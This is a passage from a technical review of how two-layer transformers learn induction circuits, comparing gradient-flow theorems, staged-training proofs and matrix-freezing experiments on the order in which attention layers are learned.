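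$$A_1=\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+2n-2},\qquad A_2=\frac{e^{\beta A_1}}{e^{\beta A_1}+2n-1}.$$

$A_1$ is the share of attention that the correct label gives to its own item in the first layer. $A_2$ is the share that the query gives to the correct label in the second layer. $A_1$ appears inside the second-layer exponential because the query can match only as much of the item as the label has retrieved.

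The prediction is γ times the average of the vectors that the query attends to. Its squared distance from the correct label is

$$L=(1-\gamma A_2)^2+\frac{\gamma^2(1-A_2)^2}{2n-1}.$$

The first term is the shortfall in the correct label, and the second is what the other 2n − 1 vectors contribute to the prediction by mistake. Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, so each coordinate changes at a rate equal to its negative derivative. Rearranged in terms of the two shares, the published derivatives are

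$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt}=2\left[A_2-\gamma\left(A_2^2+\frac{(1-A_2)^2}{2n-1}\right)\right],$$

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}=g\,A_2(1-A_2)\,A_1,\qquad
\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=g\,A_2(1-A_2)\,\beta A_1(1-A_1),$$

$$g=-\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_2}=2\gamma\left[1-\gamma A_2+\frac{\gamma(1-A_2)}{2n-1}\right].$$

The factor g is the benefit of attending more to the correct label, and it equals 2γ while attention is uniform. The rate for β therefore depends on γ, and the rate for α depends on both γ and β. These are the same dependencies as in the three single steps, but the formulas here also give the speeds.

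The directions for α, β and γ in the full weight matrices all have length $\sqrt d$, so ranking the three derivatives gives the same order as ranking the gradient signals defined at the start.

### An illustration with 32 tokens

In the following toy example, the query attends to 32 tokens, both attention shares start at 1/32, and the loss is half the squared distance, which halves every rate above. (In the exact model with n = 16, the first-layer share starts at 1/31 because the label does not attend to itself.) The table gives the negative derivative of the loss with respect to each coordinate.

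| State | γ | β | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = β = γ = 0 | 1/32 ≈ 0.031 | 0 | 0 |
| γ = 0.5, α = β = 0 | 0.016 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 |
| γ = β = 0.5, α = 0 | 0.016 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

In the first row, the derivative for γ is simply $A_2$, the share of the correct label in the average. In the second row, the derivative for β is

$$\gamma\,A_2(1-A_2)\,A_1=0.5\times\frac1{32}\times\frac{31}{32}\times\frac1{32}\approx4.7\times10^{-4}.$$

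In the last row, the derivative for α is

$$\gamma\,A_2(1-A_2)\,\beta A_1(1-A_1)\approx0.5\times\frac{31}{1024}\times0.5\times\frac{31}{1024}\approx2.3\times10^{-4}.$$

The first signal for γ is about 66 times as large as the first substantial signal for β. The signals for β and α differ by a factor of only about two.

### Why context length enters squared

While attention is uniform, the rate for γ simplifies to (1 − γ)/n, so γ reaches 1/2 at about time 0.69n and then levels off near 1. γ grows because the correct label makes up 1/(2n) of the average that the untrained second head returns, so predicting a multiple of this average is better than predicting zero. By the time γ reaches 1/2, β has grown only to about 0.1/n.

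The rate for β is γ/(2n²) because a small increase in β helps only in proportion to the product of two attention shares. About 1/(2n) of the query's attention goes to the correct label, and about 1/(2n) of that label's attention goes to its item. If n doubles from 16 to 32, the signal for γ halves and the signal for β falls to a quarter.

The rate for α depends on the same two shares, with β as an extra factor. It is therefore also of order 1/n² once β has reached a moderate size, but it is far smaller before that. From these rates, Muşat and colleagues derive their Theorem 2. With T for the emergence time of a coordinate at the threshold of 1/2, it states that

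$$T_\gamma<T_\beta<T_\alpha,\qquad T_\gamma=\Theta(n),\quad T_\beta=\Theta(n^2),\quad T_\alpha=\Theta(n^2).$$

Here Θ(n²) means that for large n the time lies between two fixed multiples of n². The proof bounds the rates in each phase and requires n to be large enough for the phases to separate.

The theorem thus puts the output matrix ahead by a factor that grows with n, but it separates the two key-query matrices only by a constant factor. To estimate this constant, divide the rate for α by the rate for β, which gives β(1 − A₁). For large n the first-layer share A₁ is negligible at this stage, so α ≈ β²/2. β reaches 1/2 at a time of about 0.96n², when α is about 1/8, and α reaches 1/2 at about 1.71n², when β is about 1.

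The same relation shows that the order of the last two depends on the threshold. Since β²/2 exceeds β once β is above 2, α eventually overtakes β. With n = 16 and a threshold of 3, α would emerge first, when β is about 2.7. That threshold is at least as reasonable as 1/2, because a first-layer score of 3 gives the label's own item 40% of the attention, while a score of 1/2 gives it only 5%. "Second layer before first" therefore describes the early growth of the scores, and the first-layer score can still reach a higher threshold first.

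Muşat and colleagues checked the theorem by training the three coordinates at different values of n. They used orthogonal inputs, zero initialization, the query on the last pair, d = 256, batches of 64 sequences and a learning rate of 100. The emergence times followed the predicted order and the quadratic curve. For α and β, they lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 to make the separation easier to see. For n = 16, the equations give emergence times of about 70 for β and 240 for α at the lower threshold. The ratio is 3.5, compared with 1.7 at the original threshold.

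The experiment confirms the algebra and the asymptotic formula, but it is a weak test of the assumptions. With orthogonal inputs and the query on the last pair, every sequence gives exactly the same loss, so the batches contain no sampling noise. The simulation essentially solves the theorem's equations in discrete steps.

### Which assumptions the order depends on

The zero start matters most. It makes the signals for β and α exactly zero at first and keeps training within the 19 directions. Muşat and colleagues treat it as an approximation to small random weights, which plausibly gives the right order as long as the random values are far below the threshold. A large starting value can change the order. For example, if β starts at 1.5, α grows about 1.5 times as fast as β as soon as γ is positive. If β starts below zero, α initially moves in the wrong direction.

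The result also depends on all three coordinates sharing one learning rate. The factor of n between γ and β is a difference in gradient size, much of which an optimiser such as Adam removes by dividing each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Muşat and colleagues trained the ordinary two-layer transformer mentioned earlier with AdamW, a variant of Adam, but they examined its final weights, not the order in which its matrices were learned.

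Restricting the model to three coordinates rules out competition from other solutions. The ablation supports this restriction for the item-label task, where the labels are new in every sequence, so there is nothing to memorise. The theorem does not give the order in which the coordinates emerge when all 19 can move.

Orthogonal inputs are mainly a convenience, because they remove interference and give a closed-form expression for the loss. The factors of 1/n come from the averaging in the two attention layers, which happens with any inputs.

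The position of the query affects the timing more than the order. An untrained first head gives the label of pair q a share of 1/(2q − 1) for its own item, so the last pair has the weakest signal. With n = 16, this share is 0.03 for the last pair but 0.15 on average over all pairs. Later positions also retrieve some of the queried item, which cancels part of the gain, but a randomly placed query would still make the first signal for β three to four times as strong. This advantage grows roughly as log n, so the exact n² law for β is specific to the case Muşat and colleagues analysed.

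In this reduced circuit, α and β affect the prediction only through the product $\beta A_1$, so the ratio of their rates is β(1 − A₁) for any loss, not only the squared loss. The lead of γ, however, depends on whether the average over the context improves the prediction, and that depends on both the loss and the task.

### Nested softmaxes and the sudden drop in loss

An earlier three-parameter model used cross-entropy loss. In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, first posted in 2023, Reddy (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only network with a three-layer classifier on top, using a similar item-label task. By default, the context had 8 pairs and there were 32 possible labels. Accuracy on new items rose slowly and then jumped to nearly 100%, in much the same way across six random seeds.

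During the slow phase, the network learned to choose at random among the labels in the context, which raised its chance of a correct answer from 1/32 to 1/8. The first layer's attention to the previous token and the second layer's attention to the correct label both appeared at the jump. These measurements are consistent with the output stage learning before the attention layers, but they don't show which attention layer learned first.

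Reddy then replaced the attention layers with a hand-built circuit while still training the classifier. One parameter controlled attention to the previous token, another controlled the match between query and retrieved item, and a third controlled the query's general preference for labels over items. The jump remained when Reddy fixed the third parameter at zero, so it did not require that preference.

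To explain the jump, Reddy wrote down a simpler loss with three parameters. As Muşat and colleagues point out, they correspond to α, β and γ, although Reddy uses the letters β₁, α and ξ for them. In the present notation, with C possible labels,

$$L=\log\!\big(1+(n-1)e^{-z}+(C-n)e^{-z'}\big),$$

$$z=\gamma\,\frac{e^y-1}{e^y+2n},\qquad z'=\gamma\,\frac{e^y}{e^y+2n},\qquad y=\beta\,\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+n}.$$

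The quantity z is how far the correct label's logit exceeds those of the other labels in the context, and z′ is how far it exceeds those of labels not in the context. The formula contains three nested softmaxes. The first-layer softmax determines y, the second-layer softmax turns y into z and z′, and the output softmax turns z and z′ into a probability.

When α, β and γ are all zero, the negative derivative of the loss with respect to γ is (C − n)/(C(2n + 1)), or 0.044 for C = 32 and n = 8, and the derivatives with respect to α and β are zero. In Reddy's simulation, γ rose gradually, and then α and β grew rapidly as the loss dropped abruptly, which Reddy calls a cliff. Reddy chose this loss to capture the main features of the circuit and did not derive it from the full network. Muşat and colleagues later proved, for their own task and architecture, why training stays within a few such directions,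 and their ablation supports reducing them to three.

The nesting makes the drop abrupt because the coordinates strengthen one another's gradients. A larger β increases the signal for α. As α grows, the label retrieves a clearer copy of its item, which increases the signal for β. In the squared-loss model with large n, substituting α ≈ β²/2 into the rate for β gives

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{e^{\alpha}}{2n^2}\approx\frac{e^{\beta^2/2}}{2n^2}.$$

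The speed rises faster than exponentially in β. If the formula held indefinitely, β would become infinite at about time 2.5n². But the growth slows once the first head attends mostly to the right item, and by then the loss is falling quickly. Solving the full equations of Muşat and colleagues numerically for n = 16 gives approximately the following.

| Time | γ | β | α | First-layer share $A_1$ | Second-layer share $A_2$ | Loss |
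|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.00002 | 0.03 | 0.031 | 0.98 |
| 260 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.032 | 0.97 |
| 450 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.033 | 0.97 |
| 600 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| 625 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| 630 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.06 |

The loss falls by only 6% in the first 600 units of time, then by almost all the rest in the next 30. During the long plateau the scores grow steadily, but they are too small to focus the attention.

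The table also shows that the formal emergence time comes before the sudden drop in loss. The last of the three coordinates passes 1/2 at a time of about 450, when the query gives the correct label only 3.3% of its attention, up from 3.1% at the start, and the loss has hardly moved. The sudden drop comes about 40% later. Both times grow like n², so the scaling law still holds for the drop, but the theorem gives the time when the weights grow rather than when the behaviour appears.

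In Reddy's loss, γ loses its early lead when every possible label appears in the context, so that C = n. Choosing a label from the context is then no better than choosing any label at all. The derivative for γ at zero is therefore also zero, and the starting point becomes a saddle point, a flat spot from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Near this point, the loss depends on γ and β only through their product. Each grows at a rate proportional to the other, with the same constant, so neither grows ahead of the other. Reddy tested this case in the hand-built circuit with eight labels, all present in every context. Only two of six runs learned to solve the task from the context, and the other four settled slowly into a worse solution. The full network also learned the circuit reliably only when C was larger than n.

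The other extreme is a model whose output stage is partly in place before training starts. Reddy suggests that weight tying, in which the input and output embeddings share the same values, could align the classifier with the labels from the beginning and make the slow phase unnecessary. The architecture would then make γ large at the start, and training would show only the order of β and α.

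## Theories that train the layers in stages, and why their orders differ

In three theories published in 2024, the first attention layer trains before the second, the reverse of the order that Bietti, Muşat and their colleagues derived. All three divide training into stages, and in each stage gradient descent changes one group of weights while the others stay fixed. This makes the equations simple enough to solve, but it also means that the theorist chooses the order.

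As in the single-step calculation, zero weights in the second layer would block the first layer's gradient, so a proof can train the first layer first only if something above that layer starts at a nonzero value. This constraint could explain why the papers train the layers in different orders, but only if each paper's starting values are consistent with it.

### Learning the previous token before the match

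Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, used sequences that each have their own random table π, where π(s′|s) is the probability that token s′ follows token s. The model has to estimate this table from the context. If a has been followed by b three times and by c once, the best simple guess after the next a is b with probability 3/4. An induction circuit can make this estimate by attending equally to every token that followed an earlier a. In the general version of the task, each token depends on one earlier token, its parent, which may be at any distance. The arrangement of parents is the same in every sequence, so the model can store it in its weights. When the parent is always the preceding token, the sequence is a Markov chain and the solution is the induction circuit.

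The model has only two trainable matrices. The first-layer key-query matrix $W_K^1$ holds a score for every pair of positions, and the second-layer matrix $W_K^2$ holds a score for every pair of tokens. The model learns no output matrix, because the predicted probability of a token is the total attention that the second head gives to that token's occurrences, so the output coordinate γ is 1 from the start.

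Training starts from $W_K^1=0$ and $W_K^2=\beta_0 I$, where $\beta_0$ is a small positive number and $I$ is the identity matrix. The second head therefore starts out attending slightly more to positions that carry a copy of the current token. Nichani and colleagues prescribe the training order in their algorithm, which trains only $W_K^1$ in the first stage and only $W_K^2$ in the second.

Because $\beta_0$ is small, the second softmax is nearly linear. Let s be the current token, $a_{ij}$ the first head's attention from position i to position j, and $\hat\mu(s')$ the frequency of s′ in the context. The predicted probability of s′ is then approximately

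$$\hat\mu(s')+\frac{\beta_0}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big(\mathbb 1\{s_i=s'\}-\hat\mu(s')\big)\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,\mathbb 1\{s_j=s\}.$$

The first term is a prediction from token frequencies alone. The first head's entire contribution is in the second term, multiplied by $\beta_0$. If position i attends to a position j that holds the current token, the second head attends slightly more to i, and the model predicts the token at i more strongly. This helps when the token at i tends to follow the token at j.

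The gradient measures how often that happens. For the scores with which position i looks back, it is

$$-\nabla_i L\approx\frac{\beta_0}{VT}\,J(a_i)\,g_i,\qquad g_{ij}=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{s,s'}\frac{\pi(s'\mid s)}{\mu(s')}\,P(s_j=s,\;s_i=s')\Big]-1,$$

where $J(a_i)=\mathrm{diag}(a_i)-a_ia_i^\top$ is the derivative of the softmax and μ(s′) is the long-run frequency of s′. The ratio π(s′|s)/μ(s′) is above 1 when s makes s′ more likely than usual. The value $g_{ij}$ is therefore large if positions j and i often hold such pairs.

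At the parent, $g_{ij}$ equals the χ² mutual information, a standard measure of dependence that is zero for independent tokens and grows as one token becomes a better predictor of the other. Tokens further back influence the token at i only through its parent, so by the data processing inequality they cannot carry more information about it than the parent does. Nichani and colleagues use this to prove that $g_{ij}$ is highest at the parent, so the parent's score grows fastest and keeps its lead until the parent receives nearly all the attention.

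A chain with two tokens, a and b, shows the size of the effect. Let λ be the probability that a follows a minus the probability that a follows b. For a position k steps back, the formula reduces to the average of $\lambda^{k+1}$ over all chains. If the two probabilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, this average is 1/6 for the previous token, 1/15 for the token three steps back, and 0 for both the position's own token and the token two steps back. The previous token therefore has the strongest signal, two and a half times that of the token three steps back.

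The first stage is slow. For a Markov chain, the number of steps times the step size is of order $T^2\log T/\beta_0$. The theorem requires $\beta_0$ to be at most of order $T^{-3/2}$, so this product is at least of order $T^{3.5}\log T$. In the second stage, the strength of the match grows from $\beta_0$ to order $\log T$, which brings the loss close to its minimum.

Nichani and colleagues also trained a fuller two-layer model on the same task, with the output matrix included and all weights starting at zero. Across 20 random arrangements of parents, with sequences of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 3, positions with a parent put an average of 84% of their first-layer attention on it. This supports the theory's account of the final solution, but the starting values differ from those in the proof. With all weights at zero, the output matrix has to change before either attention layer can. The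 published plots show the weights only at the end of training, so they don't show which attention layer changed first.

### Several parents and a feed-forward layer

*Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) extends the task to chains in which each token depends on several earlier ones. Its model has a feed-forward layer between the two attention layers. Each first-layer head copies the token at one particular distance, such as one or two steps back. The feed-forward layer then selects which of these copies to combine, and the second attention layer compares the combination at each earlier position with the combination at the position to be predicted. A single number, which the paper calls a, sets the strength of this comparison and has the same role as the coordinate β.

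In their proof, Chen and colleagues train the feed-forward layer, then the first attention layer, then β. They say they use this staging "primarily for analytical convenience" and report similar convergence when they train the whole model at once.

The feed-forward layer learns to select the combination of earlier tokens with the highest modified χ² mutual information. The modification multiplies the information in a combination by the probability of the values those tokens take. This penalises longer combinations, which recur less often in a context and so give the model fewer examples from which to estimate what comes next.

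Two starting values make this order possible. The first is β, which starts positive but no larger than order $T^{-3/2}$. If β were zero, neither of the lower layers would receive any gradient.

The second is in the first attention layer, where each head starts with a preference for its own distance. This preference is much stronger than the slight break in symmetry between heads that Chen and colleagues describe. Their condition requires the product of the heads' squared attention weights on their own distances to be at least $1/(1+\Delta/14I)$, where I is the information of the best combination and Δ is its lead over the second-best. The empty combination has zero information, so Δ cannot exceed I, and the product is at least 14/15. Each head therefore gives more than 96% of its attention to the intended token before training begins.

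This initial advantage lets the feed-forward layer learn before the first attention layer. If all the heads averaged over the same window, their outputs would be identical, and the feed-forward layer could tell combinations of heads apart only by how many heads they included. When each token's only parent is the token before it, the condition means that the model starts with an almost complete previous-token head. The second stage sharpens this head, so the analysis of that stage does not explain how the head first forms.

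### A first layer trained through a different head

Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, asked how a model moves from simple local patterns to an induction circuit. Their target has two parts. The first is a 4-gram rule (a prediction from the last three tokens) that outputs the token two places before the current one. The second is the output of an induction head. Their weights are r/(1+r) and 1/(1+r), respectively, so r is the size of the local part relative to the induction part. Tokens are random real numbers, and the loss is squared error.

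A 4-gram rule was chosen over a simpler one because a model with a working previous-token head already has the current and previous tokens at the last position. Rules that need only these two tokens would be trivial by the time the induction head formed.

The first layer has one trainable number, α, which sets how heavily each position weights the one before it. In the second layer, a positional head with value weight g fits the 4-gram part, and an induction head with value weight γ fits the other part. The induction head's match strength is the product of a query weight and a key weight, $\beta=w_Qw_K$. Wang and colleagues train α alone in the first stage and all the second-layer weights in the second.

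In the main text, every weight starts at the same small positive value σ. The proof for the first stage uses different initial values, with $w_Q$ and $w_K$ at zero. The induction head then averages over the context regardless of what the first layer does, so no gradient reaches the first layer through it. As a result, α receives gradient only through the 4-gram head, and receives none if g is zero.

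A previous-token head also helps the 4-gram head, which has to output the token at position T−2. If the first layer copies each token one position forward, that token is available at position T−1, close to the end of the sequence, where a positional head can easily attend to it. The first layer therefore learns the copying that the induction circuit needs by helping the 4-gram head. It approaches perfect copying slowly, because its rate of growth shrinks like $e^{-\alpha}$, but the analysis of the second stage assumes that the copying is already perfect.

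In the second stage the order is a result of the dynamics. Wang and colleagues prove that training passes through four phases:

- The loss on the 4-gram part falls by 99%, while the loss on the induction part keeps at least 99% of its initial value.
- The induction part stays on a plateau for a time of order $(1+r)^2\,T\log(1/\sigma)/w_*^2$, where $w_*$ is the target value of the query and key weights.
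- The induction part drops abruptly.
- Both parts converge.

The plateau is long because the query and key weights are separate factors. Each one's gradient is proportional to the other, so both grow exponentially from their starting value σ, and a smaller σ makes the plateau longer. The loss on the induction part also starts small, of order 1/T, which weakens its gradient further.

Their theorem follows the loss, but expanding the loss for small weights also gives the order within the induction head. Writing w for the common value of $w_Q$ and $w_K$, and $\gamma_*=1/(1+r)$ for the target of γ, the leading terms are

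$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt}\approx\frac{\gamma_*-\gamma}{T},\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}\approx\frac{\gamma_*^2w_*^2}{T}\,w\quad\text{once }\gamma\approx\gamma_*.$$

With the paper's values of T = 40, r = 1, $w_*$ = 0.49 and σ = 0.01, the output weight γ reaches half its target after about 30 units of time, while the second-layer key-query weight w takes about 2,000, although both train together. This matches the first part of the top-down order. The first layer comes before both only because it is trained in an earlier stage.

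Wang and colleagues also trained an ordinary two-layer, two-head transformer on the text dataset wikitext-2, training both layers together. The positional parameters grew first. The query and key matrices grew slowly, then rapidly as the loss left its plateau. This agrees with the split between positional and matching weights, but the plot combines each kind of parameter across both layers, so it cannot show which layer's parameters grew first.

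### A first-layer signal that depends on the second layer

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Edelman, Edelman and colleagues used nearly the same Markov-chain task as Nichani and colleagues, mostly with vocabularies of two or three tokens. They found instead that the learning signal for the first layer depends on how close the second layer's weights are to their correct values.

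Their minimal model shows where this dependence comes from. It has no softmax and no trainable output matrix. The score that the current position t gives to an earlier position s is

$$\text{score}(t,s)=\sum_{r\le s}v_{s-r+1}\,W(x_t,x_r),$$

where the vector v belongs to the first layer and the matrix W to the second. The entry $v_2$ is the weight on the previous token, and W(x, y) is the strength of the match between tokens x and y. The induction circuit needs $v_2$ to dominate v and the diagonal of W to dominate W.

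The score is a product of the two layers, so each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weights. Suppose the entries of v start equal and positive, and the entries of W also start equal. Every token then matches every other equally well, so it makes no difference which earlier token the first layer retrieves. The second layer learns first, because an equal mixture of earlier tokens still contains the previous one, which gives the diagonal of W a weak but useful signal. As the diagonal rises above the rest of W, $v_2$ starts to receive a signal too. Nichani and colleagues describe the theory in this paper as an analysis of two gradient steps for chains on two tokens, so it covers only the beginning of training.

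The theory also predicts that, on the way to the correct solution, the first layer comes to prefer looking back an odd number of tokens, although only the previous token is clearly useful. Edelman and colleagues found the same preference in real transformers. The formula of Nichani and colleagues gives this pattern too, since the signals in the two-token example above were 1/6, 0 and 1/15 for one, two and three steps back. The two theories therefore predict the same pattern in the first layer, even though they train the layers in a different order.

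Edelman and colleagues observed three phases in training. The transformer first predicted all tokens with equal probability, then predicted from the frequencies of single tokens in the context, and finally switched quickly to the frequencies of pairs. The middle phase needs no focused attention in either layer, because uniform attention returns single-token frequencies. To test whether this simpler solution delays the circuit, they changed the training distribution so that single-token frequencies were no longer useful. Training then converged faster, even when they evaluated the model on the original distribution. They conclude that the simple solution may delay the correct one.

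### What starting values explain

| Paper | Task | Trained weights | Starting values | Order | Imposed or derived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | Markov chain, one parent per token | both key-query matrices | first layer zero; second layer $\beta_0I$ with small $\beta_0>0$; readout fixed and working | first layer, second layer | imposed |
| Chen and colleagues | Markov chain, several parents | feed-forward layer, first-layer positional weights, second-layer β | heads over 96% focused; β small and positive; readout fixed and working | feed-forward layer, first layer, second layer | imposed |
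| Wang and colleagues | 4-gram rule plus induction | first-layer α; second-layer positional, value, query and key weights | small and positive, but query and key weights zero in the first-stage proof | first layer, second layer; within the induction head, γ before β | first layer before second imposed; the rest derived |
| Edelman and colleagues | Markov chain, two or three tokens | first-layer v, second-layer W | at least one layer non-zero, or neither gets a gradient; readout fixed and working | second layer, first layer from a uniform start | derived from the gradient |

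A simple way to test the explanation is to set the relevant weight to zero. In the model of Nichani and colleagues, $\beta_0=0$ removes the whole first-layer gradient, so the first stage would never begin. In the model of Chen and colleagues, $\beta=0$ stops the first two stages. Both orders therefore depend on having a slightly formed second layer and a working readout when training starts.

But a non-zero start only lets the first layer learn first, without making it faster. The gradient of $W_K^1$ in the proof of Nichani and colleagues contains the factor $\beta_0$, and the gradient of $W_K^2$ does not. In the three-coordinate model of Muşat and colleagues, the first-layer coordinate α grows about β times as fast as the second-layer coordinate β while attention is still nearly uniform. For a sequence of 20 tokens, $T^{-3/2}$ is about 0.011. If $\beta_0$ had this value and the same ratio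 applied, the first-layer coordinate would begin at about 1% of the speed of the second-layer one. It would be faster from the start only if $\beta_0$ were above 1, roughly ninety times larger. So if Nichani and colleagues had trained both matrices together instead of freezing the second layer's, the second layer would probably have grown first.

The same reasoning applies to the second layer in Chen and colleagues' model, where β has the same upper limit. It does not apply to their first attention layer, because that layer starts close to its final form. One could say that the first layer is learned first even without the staging, but only because of its starting values.

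The explanation holds in a modified form for the theory of Wang and colleagues. The early gradient reaches the first layer through the 4-gram head, which is not part of the induction circuit. Setting that head's value weight to zero stops the first stage, whereas setting the induction head's query and key weights to zero leaves it intact. If all the weights trained together, the gradient through the 4-gram head might still train the first layer to copy the previous token long before the induction head formed. This is the only one of the four cases in which the first layer could plausibly learn before the second without any freezing, and it depends on a task that rewards looking back for a reason other than induction.

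The result of Edelman and colleagues fits the explanation, because their first layer has no useful signal until the second layer has begun to match tokens. Their result also makes the choice of task an unlikely cause of the disagreement, since Nichani and colleagues use Markov chains too. The theories also differ in that Bietti and colleagues need a vocabulary much larger than the sequence length, while Nichani and colleagues assume the opposite. This ratio affects how well the useful signal stands out from noise, but in both cases the first-layer gradient contains the second layer's weights as a factor.

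### Staging in later proofs

Staging remained common after 2024. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) treats Markov chains in which a token may depend on any number of preceding ones. The training algorithm in its theorem first optimises the positional weights of the first attention layer, then freezes them and trains one remaining weight with a separate learning rate, so the order is again part of the algorithm. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) fixes the first layer to copy each token's predecessor and trains only the two heads of the second layer. Such a proof can show how a second layer uses a finished previous-token head, but not which layer learns first.

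Two proofs cover deeper transformers whose layers are trained from the bottom up, though neither concerns the induction circuit. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), each layer has its own training stage and its own loss. A single gradient step is enough to train a layer if the layers below it are already well trained and all those above it are zero. The zero weights above do not block the gradient, because each stage's loss depends directly on what that stage's layer computes. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025), the layers are also trained in sequence, using data of increasing difficulty. One of its lemmas also covers training on mixed data, where the later layers only have to be small rather than exactly zero. In both cases, the training signal gives the lower layers something to learn before the upper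 layers work, much as the 4-gram rule does in the model of Wang and colleagues.

The theorem of Muşat and colleagues does not rely on training the layers in stages. In its setting, nothing above the first layer is in place at the start, and no other task trains the first layer to attend to earlier tokens, so only the top-down order is possible.

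## Experiments that freeze, clamp or probe individual matrices

If the top-down theories are right, a matrix should learn nothing useful until the matrices above it have learned something. In 2023, Bietti and colleagues tested this by holding chosen matrices at their initial values for the first 300 training steps and measuring what the others learned in the meantime.

### Freezing matrices for 300 steps

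The training sequences used 65 different characters, most of which followed one another with the frequencies found in Shakespeare's plays. The exceptions were five trigger characters, drawn at random for each sequence. Each trigger had a fixed successor within the sequence, chosen uniformly at random. Every training step used 512 new sequences of 256 characters. The simplified two-layer transformer, with d = 128, was trained with stochastic gradient descent at a step size of 0.2 and momentum of 0.9.

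In the freezing runs, Bietti and colleagues removed the feed-forward layer and computed the loss only on tokens that follow a trigger, from the trigger's second occurrence onwards. A complete induction circuit can predict all of these tokens, and the three matrices are not also trained on other regularities in the data.

Accuracy can't show which matrix has learned, so they used the memory recall probe. Let $\mathcal M$ be the set of wanted pairs, each with an input vector $u_i$ and an output vector $v_j$. The recall of a trained matrix W is

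$$\text{recall}(W)=\frac{\text{number of pairs in }\mathcal M\text{ with }v_j^\top W u_i>v_k^\top W u_i\text{ for every }k\neq j}{\text{number of pairs in }\mathcal M}.$$

A random matrix gets about 1.5% of the pairs right when there are 65 candidates. The probe uses only the ranking of the scores, so it can detect learning long before the model's behaviour changes. For the two key-query matrices, the formula as written compares queries for a fixed key, whereas softmax compares keys for a fixed query. A clean associative memory passes both tests, but a noisy one might pass only one.

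Neither key-query matrix learned its associations while $W_O^2$ was frozen. With both key-query matrices frozen, $W_O^2$ still learned the correct associations, although prediction accuracy stayed poor. It needed only a few steps at d = 128 with a tuned step size, and learned more slowly at smaller dimensions.

Bietti and colleagues then let $W_O^2$ train and froze one key-query matrix at a time. $W_K^2$ learned more easily with $W_K^1$ frozen than $W_K^1$ did with $W_K^2$ frozen. Training both together worked better still, and they suggest that a feedback loop may be the reason. The equations for continuous training contain such a loop between α and β.

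The frozen matrices held random values, not zeros, so they passed on some gradient. A rough calculation shows why this gradient helped so little. The signal for $W_K^2$ is proportional to how strongly $W_O^2$ links a retrieved token to the prediction of that token. In a random matrix with entries of variance 1/d, this link is equally likely to be positive or negative. Its typical size is 0.09 at d = 128, but its average over 65 equally likely successors is only about 0.01, with a random sign. In a trained output matrix, all the links are positive, so they add up.

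A similar cancellation explains the difference between the two key-query matrices. A random $W_K^2$ scores some tokens positively against their own copies and others negatively, so different triggers push $W_K^1$ in opposite directions. A random $W_K^1$ is less disruptive because the unfocused first head still passes on a little of the preceding token.

$W_K^1$ also learned unevenly, with its associations for the first 64 positions forming much faster than those for later positions. Bietti and colleagues suggest that this is because the previous-token head only has to work at the first occurrence of each trigger, which is usually early. If characters were independent, a character that makes up 5% of the text would appear within the first 64 positions in about 96% of sequences, and one that makes up 1% in about 47%. The factor 1/t in the single-step formula for $W_K^1$ also favours early positions.

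Frequency had a similar effect on $W_K^2$. In a model trained with three random triggers per sequence, $W_K^2$ had weaker associations for some triggers than for others, apparently because capital letters are rare. The associations in $W_O^2$ were about equally strong. A matrix is therefore not learned at a single moment, and how late $W_K^1$ appears to be learned depends on whether the probe covers 64 positions or all 256.

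### Trained embeddings and several heads

Bietti and colleagues also trained a model closer to a normal transformer, with trainable embeddings, a feed-forward network with ReLU units (which set negative values to zero) and normalisation before each layer. Its loss, accuracy and recall curves resembled those of the simplified model, even though the embeddings that define the target associations changed during training. This supports the description of the matrices as associative memories in a more realistic model. It doesn't extend the freezing results, because all the parameters were trained from the start.

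With four heads per layer, the individual matrices became harder to identify. One first-layer head accounted for most of the attention to the previous token, but the second-layer heads shared the induction behaviour, so it was unclear which second-layer key-query matrix to probe. A head that stores a quarter of the associations could look poorly trained even if the four heads together had learned all of them.

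Trainable embeddings also affect what one can infer from freezing. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze all the query and key matrices at random values throughout training, but trained the embeddings, value matrices and feed-forward layers. These models still reached 97.01% accuracy on a retrieval task with up to 30 key-value pairs and 96.73% on a task that chains several induction steps. Fixing the attention weights themselves at random values, so that they no longer depended on the input, reduced accuracy to 11.24% and 48.58% respectively.

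An attention score depends on two vectors and the key-query matrix between them, so if the matrix is frozen, training can still change the vectors until the right pairs score highly. Bietti and colleagues froze the embeddings in their model, so the matching had to be learned in the key-query matrices. They found that the circuit needs focused attention, which only these matrices could provide in their model. In a standard transformer, part of the gradient signal may go to the embeddings or earlier layers instead.

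### Supplying parts of the circuit during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used the opposite intervention, which they call clamping. At every training step, they replaced part of the model's computation with its ideal output and let gradients train the rest. If the rest then learns much faster, the replaced part had been slowing its learning.

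Each sequence in the task contains two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a query image that matches one of the two. The model has to give the matching image's label. The default dataset has 50 characters and 5 labels, and the labels are reassigned in every sequence. The model has two attention layers with eight heads each and no feed-forward layers, and was trained with Adam.

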